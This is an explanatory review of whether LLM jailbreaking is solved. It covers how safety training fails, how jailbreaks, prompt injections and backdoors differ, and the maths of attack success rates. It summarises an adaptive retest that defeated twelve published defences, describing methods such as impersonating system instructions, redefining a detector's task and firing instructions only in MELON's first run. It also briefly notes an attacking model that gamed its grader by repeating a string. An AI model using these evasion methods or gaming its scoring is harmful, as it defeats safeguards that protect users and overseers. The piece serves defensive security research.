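# Whether Jailbreaking of Large Language Models Has Been Solved

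## What a jailbreak is and what solving the problem would mean

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Users of ChatGPT were sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after its release in November 2022, and developers have been patching their models against them ever since. It is hard to say whether they have now solved the problem, partly because people use "jailbreak" for several kinds of attack and mean different things by "solved".

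### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous collection of text. It picks up grammar, facts and programming, but also knowledge that could do harm. Later stages turn this predictor into an assistant. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the usual process. Developers filter some harmful material out of the text before pretraining. Afterwards, they train the model on curated examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then use people's ratings of its answers to train it to give the kind people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Safety training is the part of these later stages that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.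 In practice, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the datasets are too large to clear of ordinary offensive text, and the human ratings vary and contain errors.

At no point does the developer write a prohibition into the model. Training leaves behind one large set of numbers, the weights, which turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next fragment. The model refuses when the opening words of a refusal come out as the likely continuation, and that happens most dependably for requests that resemble the ones in safety training. Different wording gives different probabilities. (Developers can also put fixed checks around a model, but those are separate programs with weaknesses of their own.)

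*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early account of this weakness that later surveys still repeat. One of the two causes it proposed is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one test, the researchers told GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to open its reply to a harmful request with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase of agreement. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so GPT-4 produced the phrase. A refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text, so GPT-4 went on to give the harmful answer. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the effect disappeared.

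The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model has abilities that safety training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a standard data encoding, and the models answered them. The models had learned to read the encoding during pretraining, but had probably never seen an example of refusing a request written in it.

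The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own adversarial testing and 317 new ones. Attacks built on the two causes succeeded on over 96% of the prompts and on all 32 from the developers, which earlier safety work had specifically addressed. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, but a model can become much better at refusing plain requests while remaining just as easy to jailbreak.

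Those models are long out of date, and their failure rates are not evidence of how often current ones fail. But the pattern of refusing a request and then complying when it is reworded has persisted. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* describes a covert test that the US Government Accountability Office published in November 2026, in which four leading chatbots all refused at first and then complied once investigators reframed their requests.

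The two-cause account of such failures is less well established than its popularity suggests. Swapping the opening phrase gave it decent support by showing that wording matters in the way it predicts. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) emphasizes the second cause, arguing that safety training uses limited data and tends to overfit to its patterns, so a model that resists attack techniques individually may fail when they are combined.

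### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors

People often confuse three kinds of attack, which differ in who carries them out, what the attacker can access, and whom they harm.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks among "direct prompting attacks", which require only the ability to send the model text and read its replies (query access). Because the user gets what he wanted, the victims are mostly people outside the conversation, such as the owner of a network the user then breaks into.

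In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. An attacker sends the user an otherwise ordinary message that includes an instruction to search the mailbox for card details and forward them. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant reads the message and may carry out the instruction. The attacker doesn't need an account with the assistant, but does need what NIST calls resource control, the ability to alter a document, web page or message that the model takes in. The victim is the user or the business that runs the service.

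An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, during training, by tampering with some of the training data or with the model's weights, and may then publish the model for others to build on. The backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or phrase. It harms the people who build on the model or rely on it, and they usually see no sign of a problem until the trigger appears.

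Jailbreaks overlap with other kinds of attack. NIST notes that a backdoor's trigger phrase can itself work as a jailbreak for almost any request. The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections has caused a longer dispute. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in a March 2024 post that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). By his definition, an injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by its developer. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* keeps this definition.

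Li and Fung object to the usual classification on different grounds. They argue that prompt injection is a technique, while jailbreaking is an objective that an attacker may use the technique to reach, so listing both as kinds of attack is a category mistake. *Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024) draws the same distinction. This seems logically right, since NIST's own scheme includes "direct prompt injection", in which the user's text overrides the application's instructions, and a user who does this to get forbidden content is both injecting and jailbreaking.

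For judging defences, however, it is more useful to classify attacks by who wrote the hostile text. A safeguard that marks web pages as untrusted does not stop a user who types the request himself. A filter that looks for dangerous chemistry will miss a third party's instruction to forward an email, because its wording is harmless. It is therefore best to use "jailbreak" for attacks by the user and "prompt injection" for attacks by a third party, although some authors draw the line elsewhere.

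### What a success rate measures

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. These figures can differ widely. An attack that works on one attempt in twenty for every request has a success rate of 5% by attempts, but close to 100% by requests if the tester keeps trying.

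Measuring jailbreaks also requires a definition of success. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, but did not grade the answers for accuracy, so a confident but useless reply counted as a success. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") that a success rate always depends on the model, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge that scores the replies, as well as the attack. They tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using 100 harmful requests and three automated judges. Some success rates were low because the models were unable to carry out the disguised request, not because they were safe. Rates also changed when the researchers re-scored the same replies after giving the judge a different description of the harmful behaviour.

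Whether a defence works also depends on how hard the attacker tries. A static attack uses the same fixed set of known prompts against every defence. An adaptive attacker studies the particular defence and revises the attack until it works or the attacker gives up. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of frontier models by the research organisation FAR.AI, still count an attack as static if another language model rewrites the prompt once without seeing the target's reply. They call it dynamic if that model queries the target repeatedly and adjusts to the results. They also expect well-known prompts to do badly when copied word for word, because providers patch attacks that circulate widely. A defence that stops known prompts may therefore still fail against new ones.

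Attacks also differ in reach. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that unlocks most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking, while a narrow one unlocks little beyond a single behaviour. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if its success rate is above 75% in at least one domain. Any cut-off is arbitrary, and a method with a 70% success rate would be very useful to an attacker but would not count as universal.

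Jailbreak attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to a prompt make compliance more likely. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial access, such as the probabilities behind each word. In principle, companies that keep their weights private limit outsiders to black-box attacks. But NIST notes that attackers can use white-box access to an openly published model to develop a prompt, then try it on a closed model, where it sometimes works too.

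### Why repeated attempts matter

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

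| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a defence makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker who makes about ten times as many attempts has nearly the same overall chance of success. The defence may be enough against a person typing by hand, but it only inconveniences an attacker whose script sends thousands of queries, unless the provider notices and closes the account.

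The formula also helps in interpreting published figures. Help Net Security reports that attackers using prompt injection succeed about 50% of the time when they get ten attempts. If attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be just under 7%, and a test that allowed only one would have made the same systems look fairly resistant. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records that success rates for prompt injection have declined over time, but how reassuring that is depends on how many attempts the tests allowed.

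Real attempts are not independent, so repetition can be more or less useful than the formula suggests. Several things can make it less useful. Wei and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the model's choice of words, so sending the same prompt a hundred times is effectively the same as sending it once. Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose that attempts succeed 2% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each request the attacker has broken only about 43% of them, compared with the 63% the formula predicts. Providers may also patch a method or ban an account before the attacker finishes.

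Other departures from the formula help the attacker. He reads each reply and uses it to choose his next attempt, so his chances can rise as he goes. Crescendo, a technique that Microsoft researchers described in 2024, relies entirely on this, moving step by step from harmless questions towards the forbidden one. Kumari's *Explained* relays Microsoft's claim that fewer than ten exchanges could be enough. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, his next request in that domain no longer starts with a 1% chance of success, and neither does anyone else's if he posts the method online. The formula is best treated as a warning about single-attempt figures, since it is a poor forecast of what a determined attacker will achieve.

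### Four things "solved" could mean

People who claim that jailbreaking has been solved, or never will be, may be using any of four standards: no input jailbreaks the model, nobody knows of a universal jailbreak, finding one takes more effort than it is worth, or a successful one does little harm.

The strictest standard is that no input can jailbreak the model, so a single counterexample defeats it. Testing cannot show that a model meets this standard because there are too many possible attacks. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, which gave more than 100 million distinct variants even after they restricted how the blocks could combine, and new building blocks would add more. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance, and there is a formal proof that no finite set of guardrails is complete. A model that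 refused everything would meet the standard, so any sensible version of it, and of the other three standards, must also require the model to answer legitimate questions. Hong and colleagues found defences that reduced harmful replies but made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

A more modest standard is that nobody knows of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic uses roughly this standard when it separates methods that unblock a wide range of hacking abilities from those that elicit some information in specific circumstances. Meeting the standard shows only that nobody has found a universal jailbreak as of a certain date, and how much this means depends on the effort and skill of the people who looked. A model can also meet it while narrow jailbreaks still work, and one of those may be enough for an attacker with a particular goal.

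The economic standard, which compares the cost of finding a jailbreak with what it is worth to an attacker, comes from ordinary computer security, where people accept that a skilled attacker can break most defenses. Timm and colleagues estimate the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search through their variants. When the search finds nothing, their estimate is a lower bound on what an attacker using the same method should expect to spend, assuming there is a jailbreak to find. A cleverer method might cost less. The worth of a jailbreak is harder to estimate because it depends on who wants it, and a state's intelligence service will pay sums that would deter a lone criminal. Buyers can also share the cost or, as Timm and colleagues point out, use whichever company's model is easiest to break.

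Another view is that jailbreaks matter only for the damage they enable. By this standard, a jailbreak that yields only what a search engine or an existing criminal tool already offers hardly counts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a severity scale that reflects this idea. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scale treats the gain over existing means as the most important dimension. Success rates are a poor guide to damage because most of them record whether the model answered, not whether the answer was useful. The same bypass also becomes more dangerous as models become more capable, even if their safeguards have not weakened. In 2023, a jailbroken chatbot could often do little damage because the model itself knew little or could do little.

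## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapt

People who publish a defence usually test it against attacks that already existed when they built it, and report how rarely those attacks succeed. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had bypassed all twelve of the published defences they tested, using attacks that adapt to each one. The success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had put it near zero. The team includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper is on the 2026 programme of USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

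The researchers tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, on requests for harmful content, so only those two results are directly about jailbreaking. They tested the other ten on prompt injection, a related problem with much the same weakness, because a model has to judge text that an opponent can keep rewriting. Later work sometimes treats the whole study as a result about jailbreak defences; *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, is one example.

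### How the retest worked

The researchers considered white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers and used four families of attack. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, scores how close it came to working, keeps the most promising attempts and builds new ones from them.

Gradient attacks need white-box access because they use the model's weights to calculate how to change the wording of a prompt. They are unreliable because the calculation treats words as if they could vary continuously, so the attacker must then replace the result with the nearest real words. The researchers used gradient attacks only against RPO.

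In the reinforcement learning attacks, a second language model wrote the hostile text, and training adjusted its weights to favour whatever worked. The model had 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case. In each round it received the defended system's reply and a score, then wrote another attempt. The researchers also gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

Search attacks improve the attack text over repeated rounds, without training the model that writes it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight variants at a time from a pool of earlier attempts, another model graded them from 1 to 10, and the better ones went back into the pool. Each search could query its target up to 800 times.

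The fourth family of attacks came from more than 500 people in a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place. Shorter successful texts earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep refining an attack that already worked.

Two benchmarks supplied most of the test cases. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, such as for help with weapons or phishing emails. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles office work, messages and travel. The attacker's text is placed in something the assistant retrieves, such as a calendar entry, and the attack succeeds if the assistant carries out the attacker's task. AgentDojo also includes a ready-made attack template. The researchers ran this fixed attack alongside their own on 80 scenarios, so static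 and adaptive testing can be compared directly.

### Defences that change the prompt

A language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's web page as one continuous stream of text, with no reliable sign of which is which. Spotlighting is meant to supply that sign. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of marking untrusted text, and told the model not to obey anything in it. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, putting symbols at the beginning and end of a document cut the attack success rate by about half. Replacing every space with a special character cut it from around 50% to 3.1%, and putting the whole document into a standard data encoding cut it to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for answering questions.

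Those figures came from 1,000 documents, but every attack in them was a variation on one simple instruction to reply with a particular keyword. Hines and colleagues also warned that an attacker who learned the system prompt could easily get round the beginning-and-end symbols by inserting his own. According to Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a variant of Spotlighting worked on Gemini mainly by breaking up the text fragments that make up an attack's trigger phrases. If so, the marking may work more by garbling familiar attacks than by showing the model where a text came from, and a differently worded attack could escape it.

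In the retest, the adaptive search attack beat Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99% of scenarios. The fixed attack succeeded in 28%, only slightly below the 30% with no defence. On MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate from 5% to 1%, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 99% of the time.

Prompt Sandwiching, an even simpler defence, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model reads the request last. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, this lowered the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 21%, but the search attack succeeded in 95% of scenarios.

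*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) presents RPO, a defence in which the developer adds a short string of text to the user's prompt to make refusal more likely. An algorithm finds the string by picking the most effective jailbreak from a set, adjusting the string to counter it, and repeating. Zhou, Li and Wang reported attack success rates of 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama-2, an open model from Meta, and described the defence as resistant to adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked it on HarmBench with gradients and reinforcement learning, and report success rates of 96% and 98%.

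### Defences that retrain the model

Circuit Breakers uses training to disrupt the patterns in a model's internal computations that lead to harmful output, so that the model should stop making sense when it starts to produce some. StruQ separates the developer's instructions from outside data and trains the model to obey only those instructions. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained for the same purpose, and training on the instruction hierarchy also has this purpose.

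None of the three defences withstood the attacks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. Many of the successful texts impersonated system-level instructions, even though StruQ and MetaSecAlign are designed to teach a model to tell instructions from text that only looks like them.

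### Filters and secret tests

A filter is a detector that screens the main model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. The retest covered four filters. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, while Model Armor is a Google product whose design is not public. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search attack succeeded in 90% of scenarios against both Protect AI's detector and Model Armor, 94% against PromptGuard and 71% against PIGuard.

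PIGuard did better, but it blocked so much harmless material that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without any defence. The attacks that got through tended to read like routine office procedure, so a filter strict enough to stop them would block even more real office procedure.

The last two defences depend on a test the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. The developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement learning attacker failed at first, but midway through training it found a few partial successes and quickly refined them. Its final texts subtly redefined the task, so the detector still repeated the key while the main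 model carried out the attacker's instructions with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

MELON runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary in the second run. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the action can't have come from the user's request, so MELON attributes the action to the retrieved text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know MELON existed, and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. The rate rose because the attacking model wrote instructions that took effect only in the first run.

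### Reported and retested rates

The table gives attack success rates. The retested figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, the filters and MELON come from tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Defence | Its developers' figure | Fixed attack in the retest | Adaptive attack in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | below 2% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | – | 21% | 95% |
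| RPO | 6% (GPT-4), 0% (Llama-2) | – | 96% and 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | – | – | 100% |
| StruQ | – | – | every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | – | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | – | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | – | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | – | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | almost no attacks missed | – | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | – | 0% | 89% |

The defences did not add much work for attackers either. Successful searches against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries to find their first working text. Spotlighting raised that to 14, MELON to 20 and PIGuard to 46. These medians exclude failed searches, so they somewhat understate the number of queries an attacker needs, but a script can send 46 queries in minutes.

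### Why old prompts overstate safety

GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, is the clearest case in the data. With no added defence, it resisted AgentDojo's fixed attack in every scenario. Someone relying on that test would have concluded that it needed no protection. The search attack beat it in 75% of scenarios. And since the fixed attack already scored 0%, it couldn't have shown whether any added defence helped. (Spotlighting apparently did help here, bringing the adaptive rate down to 47%.)

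The logic is simple enough to write down. Let *S*(*a*) be the success rate of attack *a* against some defence, let *T* be the set of known attacks in a test, and let *A* be all the attacks an opponent could devise. Since *T* is part of *A*,

max *S*(*a*) over *T* ≤ max *S*(*a*) over *A*

A static test measures the left side, but an attacker who is free to choose attacks cares about the right. So a static test can show that a defence is weak, but not that it is strong. Developers also tend to widen the gap unintentionally by adjusting the defence until the attacks in *T* stop working, which lowers the left side and may hardly affect the right.

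RPO has a mathematical guarantee that assumes the attack stays the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Zhou and colleagues proved that if RPO works on a sample of *n* requests, it should work about as well on new requests of the same kind. The probability that the sample overstates the benefit by *ε* or more is at most e^(−2*nε*²), or about 14% for 100 requests and an overstatement of ten percentage points. They also argue that RPO improves resistance to unfamiliar attacks, which may well be true, but the improvement could be too small to matter.

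Researchers had already seen this happen with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make such a program mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers published many defences meant to prevent this, and other researchers kept breaking them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini, who later co-wrote the twelve-defence retest, and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images.

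By 2020 researchers accepted that defences needed adaptive testing, but they still got the tests wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, even though the developers of those defences had tried to test them adaptively. A defence's designers are perhaps not the best people to attack it, and an adaptive test is weak evidence if the attacker gave up early. The claim that RPO resists adaptive attacks looks like the same mistake.

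Image classifiers did become somewhat more resistant when they were trained on attacks that an algorithm kept optimising against them throughout training. Nasr and colleagues say this resistance was real but limited to the kind of attack used in training. RPO borrowed the idea, but its algorithm chose from a set of known jailbreaks and, to save computing, updated its choice only at intervals. These differences may partly explain why RPO failed.

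### Objections to the retest

The researchers did not limit the attackers' computing budget, so the tests may have used more computing than most real attackers would. This is a weak objection to the search results, because the successful searches needed few queries. It is a stronger objection to the reinforcement learning results, which involved training a capable attacking model that had no safety training of its own. The search attacks on filters also had unusual help, because the attacker received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas an outsider would normally learn only whether the text got through.

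People needed neither of these advantages. In the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the search covered, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison slightly favours the participants, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

How strong a defence looks in the contest also depends on whether one counts single attempts or repeated ones. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. Measured per attempt, MELON is an excellent defence. But if attempts were independent, someone with a 0.4% chance each time would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 170 attempts, and hundreds of entrants can quickly make that many. The reduction could still be valuable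 to a service that bans users after a few suspicious messages.

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the retest used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences and defined success differently for Data Sentinel than for RPO. Automated scoring can also overstate an attack's success. Against StruQ, the attacking model at one point found that it could raise its score by repeating a string many times, which was not evidence of a weakness in the defence.

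A more serious limitation is that the researchers mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas companies combine them. The MetaSecAlign tests partly address this, because they added a second defence to a specially trained model. PIGuard with MetaSecAlign let through 64% of attacks, compared with 71% when PIGuard guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also say their attacks got past several filters at once. Still, most of the twelve were research defences, not whole products with account monitoring and staff who respond to incidents, and they did not include the classifiers that AI companies run around their own commercial models.

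The twelve also did not cover every kind of defence. The researchers left out systems that settle the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them would have been certain to fail in most of the test scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks, since an assistant's next step often depends on what it reads. Where they fit, they protect the user without relying on a model to recognise an attack.

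### Testing since the retest

*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) reviewed how the field measures robustness. Of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, 20 judged attacks by success rate alone. Xu and colleagues argue that this measure misses how much attacks vary in consistency and in the resources they need, and they ran 13 existing attacks on ten models to show it. The attack with the highest average success rate, 67%, was also the least consistent. When they used it to generate ten prompts for the same question, usually some worked and others didn't.

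Averages also mislead because an attacker would use whichever attack works best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, was among the most robust models tested, with an average success rate of 23% across the 13 attacks, but one of those attacks worked on it 79.5% of the time.

They also checked whether newer models do well on HarmBench because it was in their training data. When they trained two older models on the benchmark, the average success rate of attacks fell from about 60% to 32%, so familiarity does make a model look better. But the rate fell by almost as much on new requests, and it was lower still for the best newer models, at about 20%. This suggests real progress against the 13 attacks, but the same attacks were used throughout.

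Xu and colleagues' comparison of defences has the same limitation, because they did not redesign any attack to defeat a particular defence. They tested five defences separately and measured the fraction of previously successful attempts that each one stopped. Hidden State Guard, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal activity, stopped at least 96% of these attempts for 11 of the 13 attacks. It did much worse against the other two, which spread the request over a conversation and switch languages, respectively. Circuit Breakers stopped about 90% of the successful attempts from one of the strongest attacks. Some of the 13 attacks revise their prompts in response to the target's replies, but the researchers ran them with their published settings. They acknowledge that defences based on internal activity still need to be tested against attacks designed to defeat them.

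*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims. It describes an earlier attack by Schwinn and Geisler, who broke both released Circuit Breakers models 100% of the time by making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Their attack altered the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so it needed access to the weights and would not work through an ordinary chat window. The reinforcement learning attack also reached 100%, but it used text.

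A later retest gave less lopsided results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive injections on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. No attack succeeded more than 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON or MetaSecAlign, all of which fell to most attacks in the 2025 retest. The two retests used different models and attackers, so it is hard to say whether the earlier figures were unusually high or the later attackers unusually weak. There is some reason to suspect that the later attackers were weak, because *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) finds that models resist prompt injection less well as the attacking model becomes more capable. That paper also concludes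 that the problem remains unsolved.

One type of defence has survived an adaptive test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets in a model's prompt against an attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in program code that inspected each reply before it reached the user let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result is encouraging for protecting such secrets, because the developer knows in advance what must not get out. Harmful advice can take too many forms to specify in advance, so the same approach would be much harder to apply to jailbreaks.

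Developers of injection defences have been moving towards controls outside the model that limit what an assistant can do, whatever text it reads. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that they have mostly tested these newer defences on fixed sets of attacks, as their predecessors did. It calls confidence in these defences premature and applies an adaptive test to one, Progent, whose developers had already included an adaptive analysis in an appendix.

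## Stealth attacks: harmful requests that look harmless

In a stealth attack, the attacker words or disguises a harmful request so that it looks harmless to the model or to a detector placed in front of it. Unlike a backdoor, the attack involves only the prompt. Many jailbreaks work this way. Similarly, the texts that got past the filters in the twelve-defence retest tended to read like routine office procedure.

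### Hiding the harm and sounding natural

*When Safety Detectors Aren't Enough* (Geng, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes toxic stealth, which conceals the harmful content of a request, from linguistic stealth, which keeps its language natural. A request written in cipher has toxic stealth because no harmful word appears in it, but it is visibly not ordinary English. Wrapping the request in a fluent story gives it linguistic stealth, though the story still contains the request.

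They ran eight published attacks on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025, using 50 harmful requests. To measure toxic stealth, they scored each prompt with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels text safe or unsafe. Scores below zero lean towards unsafe. Plain harmful requests averaged −0.16, two attacks built for fluency averaged −0.12 and −0.09, and four built for disguise ranged from −0.07 to 0.05. Only the cipher attack leaned towards safe. The disguised prompts also averaged between 11 and 161 grammar errors, compared with two to four for the fluent ones, and none of the eight attacks did well on both stealth and grammar.

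The eight attacks date from 2023 and 2024, and the trade-off need not be permanent. Geng and colleagues' own attack hides the request in natural prose and has the model disguise its answer too. They report an average success rate of 92% across four models.

A defender can check how improbable a prompt's text is, what the prompt appears to ask for, and what the model writes in reply, but each check misses different attacks.

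### How improbable the text is

Some early automated attacks added a string of near-gibberish to a harmful request. One of them, a gradient attack called GCG, searched for strings that made a refusal less likely. Such strings are easy to detect by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens (words or fragments of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token))

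where *p*(token) is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Here is an example with invented probabilities. For four tokens, the formula amounts to multiplying the probabilities and raising the product to the power −1/4.

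| Text | Probabilities of its four tokens | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent phrase | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.004 | about 4 |
| Random-looking string | 0.001, 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.001 | 10⁻¹³ | about 1,800 |

A filter that blocks anything above 1,000 stops the string but not the phrase. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so a fluent request for a weapon design passes as easily as one for a soup recipe.

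Averaging can also hide a short string in a long prompt. If the four odd tokens follow 36 ordinary ones with the same perplexity as the fluent phrase, the whole prompt's perplexity is only about 7. Some filters therefore score a short window of text at a time.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that both the simple and windowed perplexity filters caught every string GCG produced. The filters also let through every plain harmful request in the test set, because those were written in ordinary English. When the researchers changed the algorithm to also keep perplexity low, its attacks almost always got past the simple filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one. Filtering also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, which is far too many for a public chatbot.

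Perplexity filters are close to useless against jailbreaks that people write by hand. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and Discord, and ran a windowed perplexity filter on them at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of them. The paper reports this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but it counts the same 100 prompts at each threshold for each of six models, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds.

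Text that looks bizarre to a person can have low perplexity. In Geng and colleagues' tests, average perplexity was 2,878 for GCG prompts, 39 for plain harmful requests, and only 4.4 for prompts that drew a word with keyboard characters. Long runs of repeated symbols are probably easy to predict.

Pratap and colleagues also tested defences meant to break such a string by changing or shortening the prompt. One makes ten copies of the prompt, alters random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on the results. Another deletes progressively more from the end and runs a safety check on what remains. Neither helped much, which makes sense if the harmful meaning is spread through the whole prompt. The average attack success rate across the six models was 13.3% with no defence and between 10.7% and 16.0% with each of the five defences tested on single prompts.

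They conclude that some defences make models less safe, chiefly because altering characters raised the rate on Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from 24% to 38%. This is doubtful, because Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11% under the perplexity filter even though the filter had blocked nothing. If rates can move 13 points between runs for some unrelated reason, a 14-point rise isn't good evidence that the defence did harm.

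### What the text appears to ask for

A classifier such as Llama Guard classifies a prompt by its meaning, so it can catch fluent harmful requests that a perplexity filter passes. It can fail when the request is in a form it cannot interpret, such as a cipher, or when the wording doesn't reveal the user's purpose. A novelist, a fraud investigator and a fraudster may all ask how a particular scam works, and a classifier strict enough to stop the fraudster will also block the other two.

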